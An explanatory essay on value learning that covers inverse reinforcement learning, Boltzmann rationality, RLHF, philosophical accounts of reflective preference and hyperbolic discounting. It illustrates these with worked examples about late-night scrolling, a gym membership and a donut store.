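# Does immediate feedback mislead AI systems that try to learn what people would want on reflection?

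## How does a machine infer what people want from their choices and ratings?

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research concerned with inferring what people want from evidence such as what they do, what they click on and which of two answers they rate higher. The alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down, but for many everyday goals nobody knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would struggle to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but most people can look in the pan and judge the result. Researchers therefore collect human judgements and fit the function to them.

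Most of these judgements are immediate feedback, meaning choices, clicks or ratings that people give before experiencing the consequences. For example, people click on a headline before they read the article, and give a chatbot's tax advice a thumbs-up before they file the return. Hindsight feedback is a judgement that people give after seeing the consequences, real or simulated. The two can disagree, and either can differ from a person's reflective preference, which is what they would want after informed and unhurried thought. The harm from these disagreements depends on how a machine turns the feedback into a goal.

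### One evening in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its terms can also describe a person's choices. For example, lying in bed at eleven with a phone in hand is a *state*. The person can take one of two *actions*, scrolling or sleeping, which lead to different states the next day, tired or rested. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "scroll on four nights out of five."

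A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is in itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scrolling tonight has a reward of 2 and leads to a tired day with a reward of 1, while going to sleep has a reward of 0 and leads to a rested day with a reward of 5. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, scrolling has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 and sleeping has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Sleeping has the higher return even though its immediate reward is lower. For a person with the same reward function but a γ below 0.5, scrolling would have the higher return.

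The *value function* is the return expected from a state onward, so for someone who chooses well, being in bed at eleven has a value of 4.5. An action's *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the return from taking that action first and choosing well afterwards, which is 2.9 for scrolling and 4.5 for the alternative. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) defines an action's *advantage* as its Q-value minus the value of the state. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so scrolling has an advantage of −1.6. Scrolling has the higher reward of the two actions but the lower advantage, so what a system should infer from a click or a rating depends on which of those quantities it reflects.

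In this literature, "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in the term "value function", but something closer to what a person cares about in "value learning". Lambert (2025) complains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers use both senses without always distinguishing them.

### Running a model of behaviour backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works out rewards from what someone did, reversing ordinary planning, which starts from rewards and works out what to do. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

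The learner connects choices to wants through a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a person's wants produce their choices. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inverting such a rule. In outline, the learner takes a candidate reward function, uses the behavioural model to predict what a person with those rewards would do, and compares the prediction with the record of what the person did. It keeps the candidates that predict the record well, and there are often several. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour if the model assumes that people choose optimally. The true reward function is called identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out.

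Assuming that people always choose the best action is brittle, since one bad night would then rule out the true reward function for good. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often, with random errors:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the exponential for each available action and divides it by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. With two options, the probabilities for a given β depend only on the difference in Q. If β = 1, the person picks the better option about 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and about 88% when it is 2.

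Researchers use the Boltzmann formula partly because it is convenient and psychologists and economists were already using it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also derive it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They show that if all we know about a person is that their choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin gives a lower β. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine evidence from an expert's actions with prior knowledge, giving the learner a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single guess. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts the Boltzmann formula as the standard model.

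Boltzmann rationality allows for occasional mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise, but it cannot account for a mistake that someone makes most nights.

### A worked illustration: scrolling instead of sleeping

Suppose the person in bed scrolls on 80% of nights and sleeps on the other 20%, and a learner observes this and assumes β = 1. The odds in favour of scrolling are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Under the Boltzmann formula, those odds equal the exponential of the difference between the two Q-values, so the learner estimates that scrolling is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, units more than sleep.

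The same person might also wish they slept, with a considered view that matches the numbers above and puts sleep ahead by 1.6. Someone with those wants who chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would scroll on about 17% of nights. The observed rate is 80%, and the learner attributes the whole difference to the person's wants because this behavioural model allows no other explanation.

Changing β does not help, because scrolling stays ahead for every positive value. The inferred gap shrinks to 0.69 at β = 2 and grows to 2.77 at β = 0.5, but its size means little by itself, since, as Knox and colleagues point out, rescaling all the rewards has the same effect as changing β. More data does not help either, because a thousand more nights at the same rate would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

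The error also carries over to other decisions. The learner infers a difference in Q, which already includes the next day's reward. If it has the correct values for scrolling (2) and a rested day (5), it can match that difference only by raising its estimate of a tired day from 1 to about 4.3. A travel assistant using that estimate would have little reason to avoid booking the person on overnight flights.

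The conclusion follows from the premise that people mostly do what they themselves judge to be better, which is reasonable for many choices. The premise could hold here too, if the late scroll is the person's one free hour and the regret at breakfast is a passing mood. Or the cause may be hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that makes people reverse their plans as temptation nears. Either explanation would produce the same record of nights.

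### From choices to ratings

IRL needs somebody who can perform the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Preference-based reward learning instead fits a reward function to people's comparisons or ratings of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train the simulated robot to do a backflip.

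To get from comparisons to rewards, the method adds up the learned reward over each clip, giving totals R(A) and R(B), and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This logistic formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward function until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, because human raters make some errors even when one clip is clearly better. They left out discounting, which assumes that the rater does not care when things happen within the clip, but this is harmless for clips of two seconds.

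*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats the logistic model as a workable way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, but does not claim that human values really are single numbers. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. The learned reward function is a proxy reward, which is the function the system optimises, as distinct from the function that states what the person wants.

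*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning *what* to achieve, which comes from the user, from learning *how* to achieve it, which a reinforcement learning system can do alone. The case for this approach rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. That is plausible for backflips, where the rater can see the outcome on the screen. A person rating advice usually has only the advice to judge, since its outcome may not be known until days later.

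### The steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, carries the same method over to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became the template when they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
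2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs, so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a contractor prefers the first answer.
3. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step.

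The second step uses the same calculation as the scrolling example. If contractors prefer one answer to another four times out of five, a well-fitted reward model scores the first answer ln 4 higher, whatever their reasons.

The procedure worked by the measure it optimises, since contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But the training takes almost no account of time. Lambert explains that one prompt and one answer are a complete episode, the reward applies to the answer as a whole, and there is usually no discounting of later rewards. What happens to the user later affects the training only through the contractor's guess about it. The contractors also hadn't written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what a user intended. Early in the project, the contractors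 also judged whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a language model after its initial training on text. Lambert (2026) lists it alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It is still the main method for fitting a model to human preferences, though ratings by other AI systems now replace some of the human ones.

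### What a person knows when the signal arrives

Jeon and colleagues proposed treating all such signals as choices from a set of options, some explicit and others implied, which the learner interprets with the Boltzmann formula. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, so the learner infers that the robot's plan had a low reward. The learner treats a reward or punishment as a comparison with what the person expected. On that reading, a thumbs-up reflects the user's expectations as much as the answer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the framework to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions.

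The framework sorts signals by the options behind them. For the present question it is more useful to sort them by timing.

| Signal | When it comes | What the person knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Before opening the item | The headline, the picture, perhaps the source |
| Watch time | While the item plays | How it has been so far |
| Demonstration | While doing the task | How earlier attempts turned out, but not yet this one |
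| Thumbs-up | After reading an answer, often before using it | How the answer reads, and whether any part is easy to check |
| Paired comparison | After seeing both options | How the two compare side by side; a hired rater may never hear what came of either |

How quickly someone gives feedback matters less here than how long the consequences take to follow. A joke has had nearly all of its effect by the time someone gives it a thumbs-up, but a thumbs-up given just as quickly to mortgage advice comes decades before the full consequences of that advice.

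Immediate feedback can mislead because people cannot yet see the consequences of a choice, or because they see them and make the choice anyway. Someone who has had three hundred tired mornings from scrolling on their phone knows the consequences and still scrolls. A remedy for the first problem, such as showing people what will happen, may do nothing for the second.

### Learning one task or learning everything

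How much any of this matters depends on what the system is for. The essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the reference website Arbital, describes two aims at opposite ends of a spectrum. Narrow value learning learns the goals a person is pursuing now, such as scheduling a Tuesday appointment that inconveniences nobody or fixing a software bug without introducing others. Ambitious value learning tries to learn what a person wants over the very long term, well enough that the system could keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. Such a system might take steps, over months or years, that the person would never have chosen.

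For the narrow aim, immediate feedback is often good enough. If a system schedules an appointment badly, the person notices within days and corrects the error with the next instruction. Skalse and Abate observe that when the purpose is to imitate someone, it makes no fundamental difference whether the inferred rewards match that person's actual preferences, as long as they help with the imitation. A phone that loads the news feed at eleven has correctly learned from the 80% that its owner will probably want it.

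A system that plans the owner's evenings for the next ten years has more use for the rewards themselves, and the figure of 1.39 would mislead it every night. It would also act on its inference in situations very different from those in which anyone gave feedback, and some of its mistakes would take years to show. Leike and colleagues point out that more complex tasks require more detail about the user's intentions, and that some tasks, such as cleaning a room, can do more damage than others, such as choosing music.

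The Arbital essay defends narrow aims for AI developers on the ground that people have many clear intermediate goals, such as keeping control of the AI systems they use and better understanding what they want. A machine could learn those goals without first settling what makes a life go well. The essay also acknowledges that a sufficiently capable machine will make long-term plans much better than human ones, and that narrow learning may not be enough to steer it. One of its suggestions falls between learning intermediate goals and learning what makes a life go well. A system might learn just enough about a person to help them deliberate with fewer errors, and then count an outcome as good to the extent that the person would judge it good after long deliberation. This approach relies on the person's considered judgement instead of their clicks, and it assumes that such a judgement exists.

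## What does it mean to want something on reflection, and is there one answer?

A considered judgement might be the one a person would reach with better information, more time, their contradictions resolved, or a better character. These improvements can lead to different judgements. Philosophers also disagree about whether the judge should be the person as they are now, an improved version of that person, or a whole community. Anyone who wants a machine to learn reflective preferences has to decide which improvements count and who should judge before collecting any data.

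### Four accounts

The least demanding account of wanting something on reflection takes people as they are, without imagining improved versions of them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order desires to do something from second-order desires to have or not have some desire. The important kind of second-order desire is a second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt imagines two addicts with the same physical condition who always give in. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and wants the desire to refrain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire should win. A third, willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. All three would have the same record of drug use, so a learner with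 only that record would give them the same reward function.

On this account, the person in bed at eleven has a reflective preference for sleep if they want the desire to sleep to win, even if it loses on four nights out of five. The preference doesn't have to be wise, and Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions without serious thought. That makes the account easy to apply, since a researcher can simply ask people, but it also gives a reason to doubt it. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires, and it is unclear why they should have special authority. One could also ask whether the person wants to have that second-order volition, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that the series stops when someone commits decisively to a desire and no further question remains for them, but people can also commit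 decisively to something unwise, such as a fad diet.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) corrects false beliefs by adding information. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk will make him feel worse while water will help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. What is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place.

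The roundabout wording matters because an all-knowing person doesn't need a medical test but would want an ignorant person to have one. The improved self therefore advises Lonnie, who does not have to copy its preferences. The account also allows for ordinary evidence, since Lonnie can discover by trial and error that water works better.

Lewis (1999, first published 1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, much as in Frankfurt's account, and the ideal conditions are a full imaginative acquaintance with it. The person in bed would have to imagine vividly what the rested day would be like, not just know the statistics on sleep. "We" can be a large group with the same dispositions or, at the narrowest,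 only the speaker. Lewis admits that the theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had been disposed differently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI system should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. In a simple case, someone asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense they want box B. Changes in character are harder, and Yudkowsky judges them by people's own wishes about themselves. The system would work out these extrapolated wishes and act only where they agree. It would need more agreement to do something new than to stop something that people would predictably regret.

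| Account | Information | Time and reasoning | Consistency | Character | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | As it is | As they are | One settled volition | As it is | The person now |
| Railton | Complete | No limits or errors | No errors of reasoning | Changes only through knowledge | An informed self, advising the actual one |
| Lewis | Vivid imagining of the thing in question | As much as the imagining takes | No special requirement | As it is | "We", perhaps only the speaker |
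| Yudkowsky | More | Faster | Enough agreement between people to act on | As people wish it were | Humanity, as a machine extrapolates it |

### Is there a single informed standpoint?

Railton's adviser has to compare the lives open to a person, and David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single mind could do this. Judging a life properly requires knowing what it is like to live it, and some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, part of growing up in a secluded religious community may be having little idea of how other people live, and nobody can experience that while remembering ten years in a city. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He doubted that such an adviser would judge reliably.

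Connie Rosati raised a related worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People's temperaments affect which facts they can appreciate, so no one personality could appreciate every possible life equally well. An adviser who had changed enough to do so might be a stranger to the actual person, who would then need a reason to care what the adviser wants. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account still lacks such a reason, and that attempts to add one risk making the account circular.

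These objections are strongest for choices between whole lives, such as whether to emigrate or have children. Lonnie only needs to know what two drinks will do to him, and the person in bed only needs to know about one night and the next day. A system with narrow aims could rely on informed judgements of that kind without consulting an all-knowing adviser, but a system that plans someone's next forty years could not.

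Rosati later offered a partial solution in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). In her account, an idealised judgement counts only if the actual person, thinking calmly, would accept the conditions used to idealise them as the right ones for deciding what to care about. This gives people some control over how others improve them, but someone with poor standards for good thinking would get a poor idealisation.

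Another response is to abandon idealisation. Murphy (1999) argues that if information-improving theories of well-being fail, those who tie well-being to desire should appeal to the desires people actually have. This need not mean giving Lonnie the milk, because he actually wants to feel better and we can say he is wrong about how to do so. That reply works less well for the person in bed, who may have no false beliefs about sleep.

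Even if everyone could become fully informed, they might still disagree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this as a recurring problem for accounts like Lewis's, which define value by our responses. Lewis can restrict "we" to a smaller group. Yudkowsky's system would do nothing where wishes conflict. Smith (1989) requires agreement, defining a right act as one that all rational creatures would desire if they reasoned from valid principles. If there are no such principles, he accepts that claims about rightness are strictly false, unless we revise our concept of rightness.

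For a machine that serves one user, the more pressing possibility is that the same person could reflect in two sensible ways and reach different conclusions. None of the four accounts rules this out. For example, someone deciding whether to move abroad might reach a different conclusion depending on whether they heard the case for moving or the case for staying first.

### Preferences that people make up when asked

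Psychologists have also questioned whether people have a preference before anyone asks for it. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble when they had to pick one, but asked for more money to part with the riskier one. Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often lack a complete ranking and build an answer from whatever the question makes prominent. When people set a price, for instance, they focus more on the size of the prize, but when they choose between gambles, they give more weight to the odds.

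This matters for preference-based reward learning because side-by-side comparisons and numerical scores could teach a system opposite rankings of the same two items. Some answers could still be better than others. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued in 1999 that if people construct preferences, researchers should work out a "building code" for constructing them well. On that view, reflection would be a careful way of forming a preference, and there might be no earlier preference for it to uncover.

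Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a similar criticism of economists in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Behavioural economists who want to help people choose better often try to remove the effects of bias to find what a person "really" prefers. The critics say this assumes that each of us has a perfectly rational agent inside, trapped in an error-prone psychological shell. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control, the customer may still find the cake more tempting when it is at the front, and that is not an error in reasoning. Removing errors therefore need not leave a person with one stable preference.

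Daniel Hausman replied the same year, in *On the Econ Within*, that economists can identify and correct particular mistakes without believing in any inner agent. He has a point about Lonnie, whose mistake is easy to describe, but it's hard to say what the mistake is in the cafeteria.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a method that needs no inner agent, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice by the options available and by the circumstances that should not matter to an outside judge, such as the time of day or the order of display. They then rank one option above another only if the evidence is unanimous:

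x P\* y if and only if the person never chooses y in any circumstances where x is also available.

The ranking is never circular, even when a person's choices are. Suppose that at nine in the evening someone sets their phone to lock at eleven, and that at eleven they override the lock and scroll. They chose sleep at nine and scrolling at eleven, so neither option ranks above the other. Both rank above lying awake with nothing to do, if the person never picks that when either of the others is available. The method ranks only what the choices establish, so it leaves open whether sleep is better than scrolling, which is the question a sleep assistant would most need to settle. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. That would put sleep ahead if the person misunderstood at eleven, and scrolling ahead if they misunderstood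 at nine, but they may have understood their options both times.

The more recent *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) models a person who chooses before and after a prompt that draws attention to one kind of consequence, such as long-term effects, while the facts and options stay the same. Its assumptions about deliberation are similarly cautious. Any change in choice must favour the option that is better on the emphasised consequence, but the change need not correct a mistake. A prompt about tomorrow could therefore move someone from scrolling to sleeping, or leave them scrolling, but could not move them from sleeping to scrolling.

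If the prompts become steadily more emphatic, the model also predicts that the person will not return to an option they have abandoned. Researchers could test these predictions, but a change in the expected direction would show only that the prompt affected the person. An equally careful prompt about the value of free time might have moved them the other way.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

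These doubts would matter less if people's answers to important questions stayed the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. There were five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

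On average, people gave an answer other than their most common one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the case involved more trade-offs. These figures are percentages of answers, and the study doesn't report what share of people changed their minds. The figures also combine reversals days apart with reversals within a single session of about 22 minutes, and few people can have revised their moral outlook in that time.

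To look for deeper changes, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs and corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means that the models agree completely, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. If someone's answers vary but the models agree, the person is probably applying a steady view with some noise. If the models diverge, the person may have started to weigh the features differently. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

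The method only partly separates real change from noise, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will also shift between sessions. People with unstable answers tended to have unstable models, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two kinds of stability. The researchers split participants at the median on each measure to form four groups, and 153 people fell in the group that was unstable on both. That number doesn't show how common real change is, because a median split puts about half the sample on each side whatever the data look like.

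Even a clear shift could have two explanations. People who gave stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A system should ignore the shift if it came from tiredness, but follow it if people had worked out what mattered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation applies to an individual, and recommend asking people for their reasons. People who spent more time on the repeated pairs were slightly less consistent, even after the analysis allowed for how difficult they found each pair.

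Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish four kinds of response in the ratings that train AI systems: genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, errors in carrying out the task, and "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion but have to answer. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

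They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't carry over to ratings in general, because the researchers chose the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what a person could plausibly have an opinion about. PRISM participants also often scored several chatbots' answers together, so a greeting may have seemed worse beside a livelier one.

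PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, provides evidence that inconsistency affects the overall result. It included three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

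Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not solve these problems, because different failures need different treatment. They say researchers should discard or downweight answers from people with no opinion, but ask a better question when the answer depends on the wording. In their view, a preference is more likely to be genuine if it stays stable over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits with the person's related attitudes.

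Those are reasonable signs that there is something to learn, but they do not distinguish reflective preferences from unreflective ones. The person who scrolls on four nights out of five has a stable preference that predicts their behaviour very well. If someone thought hard about their evenings and changed their mind, their preferences would look less stable than those of someone who never thought about it.

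### When a reflective preference is bad for the person

Reflective preference can also differ from long-run interest, meaning how well a person's life goes over time. Suppose a woman spends three months deciding whether to leave her job and care at home for her father, who has dementia. She reads about what happens to carers and talks to several of them, then decides to do it. Over the six years she looks after him, her health and savings suffer and she loses touch with most of her friends. She never returns to the same kind of work. Afterwards she says, calmly, that she would do it again.

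She got what she wanted on reflection, but her own life went worse over those years than if she had found him a good care home. One could object that her life went better because it contained something she valued so highly. But if a person's interest is whatever they would choose with full information, then she made no sacrifice, and nobody who chooses with full information ever could. Mark Overvold raised this difficulty in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980), and it is a good reason to distinguish what a person wants on reflection from what is in their interest.

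An AI assistant that aimed at her long-run interest might keep steering her towards care homes, while one that aimed at her reflective preference would help her find someone to cover two nights a week.

### What experiments can measure

Researchers can't survey an idealized person like Lonnie-Plus, so their experiments use stand-ins with only some of the improvements in the philosophers' accounts.

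Researchers have tested AI advice using hindsight feedback as a stand-in for what people would want on reflection. Hindsight adds the information that Railton thought Lonnie lacked, but usually only about the option the person chose. Someone who took a tedious job seldom learns what would have happened if they had turned it down. Luck can also distort the judgement, because people may rate good advice poorly if it happened to end badly.

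Researchers can also ask people about their ideals. Some studies of social media feeds, for example, ask people what they would like to see more or less of. This is close to asking for a second-order volition. It requires no prediction about the future, and it can distinguish the willing addict from the unwilling one. But people can say they want to read more long articles without having to read any, and they may report what they think they ought to want.

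The remaining option is to collect judgements after people have had time to deliberate, or arguments or questions to consider. Some methods for training AI systems prompt such reflection before asking for a rating. Deliberation can expose contradictions that neither hindsight nor a quick question about ideals would reveal. But Ertemel's model implies that the result may depend on which consequences the prompt emphasises.

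The person in bed at eleven could give different answers depending on when and how they are asked. At breakfast, they might say they should have slept. If asked about their ideals, they might say eight hours a night and no phone in the bedroom. After talking for an hour about how they spend their days, they might decide their one free hour is worth being tired for.

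## Can preferences be inferred from someone who gives in to temptation?

Someone who sets a phone lock at nine and overrides it at eleven has reversed their preference between sleep and scrolling. Exponential discounting, which reduces a reward's value by a constant factor γ for each unit of delay, cannot explain this reversal by itself. The two hours that pass change the value of every reward by the same factor, so the plan preferred at nine is still preferred at eleven unless something else changes, such as how tired the person feels.

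Hyperbolic discounting can explain why people give in to temptation. It weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. If k = 1 and t is in days, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the step from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by only about 3%. Someone with these weights prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as $55. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they change their mind and take the $100.

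Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic curves fit people's choices better than exponential ones. They also cite a proof, going back to work by the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

### The unused gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a gym. A person can buy a membership or go home. If they buy it, they can then exercise or go home, and if they exercise, they enjoy the benefits afterwards. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the reception desk, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

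−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

which is better than going home. Once they have bought the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are only one step away, so exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

and they go home. They have learned nothing new about exercise, and their rewards are the same as before. Only the delays have changed.

Not everyone with these rewards would waste the fee. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of planning. A *naive* person assumes they will follow through, so they buy the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy it. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan they made at the start, whatever they feel like later, so they buy the membership and exercise. People with the same wants and the same impatience can therefore behave in three different ways.

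### What a learner concludes if it assumes consistency

Suppose a learner assumes exponential discounting and sees the naive person buy the membership and then go home. With the true rewards, no value of γ explains both choices. If γ is below about 0.53, the person would neither exercise nor buy. Between 0.53 and 0.59, they would exercise if given a membership, but would not pay for one. Above 0.59, they would buy and exercise.

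The learner therefore has to change the rewards. If the person chose well, buying a membership and going home must be at least as good as going straight home. The two differ only in the purchase, so the learner must infer that buying a membership is pleasant in itself.

Boltzmann rationality does not prevent this. Suppose the person buys a membership on 70% of occasions and, having bought one, exercises on only 30%. With β = 1, the learner infers that exercising is worse than going home by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. By that estimate, someone who chooses well would have no use for a membership. But the learner also infers that buying one is better than going home by 0.85, so it attributes all of that value to the purchase itself. An assistant with this reward function would have a reason to sign its user up to more gyms but no reason to help them exercise.

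A programmer could rule that out by telling the learner that paying the fee has a reward of −1. The best-fitting explanation would then be that the person hates exercising and buys memberships at random. The learner would be treating the purchase as an error, even though it was the only time the person acted on a plan to get fit.

### Building temptation into the model

A more direct solution is to give the learner a model of behaviour that includes temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents such a model, motivated by cases like the daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could correctly predict every cigarette such a person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

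Their simulated agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, but it calculates the expected utility of an action a in state s using an extra number, the delay d:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected EU of the next action, at delay d + 1

U(s, a) is the action's reward, which Evans and colleagues call its utility. When the agent acts, d is 0, so it counts immediate utility in full. For each step the agent imagines into the future, d increases by 1.

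To know what an action leads to, the agent also has to predict its own later choices. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay, d, that they use for this prediction. At the reception desk, a naive agent evaluates exercising with d = 1, the delay measured from the desk. It gets −8 + 10 = 2, so it expects to exercise. A sophisticated agent resets d to 0, because that will be the delay when it makes the choice. It gets −16 + 15 = −1, so it expects to go home.

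Evans and colleagues used the model in a small grid of streets with two branches of a donut store, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting even if it is worse overall. Suppose, with invented numbers and k = 1, that a donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and that the cafe is two steps past the donut store and gives 10 a step after arrival. Three steps before the donut store, the donut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 and the cafe 10/7, or about 1.4. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the cafe 10/4 = 2.5. A naive agent takes the shortest route towards the cafe and ends up eating donuts. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the store.

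The learner then uses this model to infer the agent's utilities from its route, along with its beliefs about which places are open, whether it is consistent, naive or sophisticated, how steeply it discounts and how noisy its choices are. It starts with equal probabilities over a range of values for each of these, calculates how likely every combination makes the observed route, and updates the probabilities. If an agent walks towards the cafe and turns into the donut store at the last moment, the learner concludes that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If the agent is naive, the cafe must be better than the donuts, or the agent would not have set off towards the cafe, but it cannot be much better, or the agent would have walked past the store.

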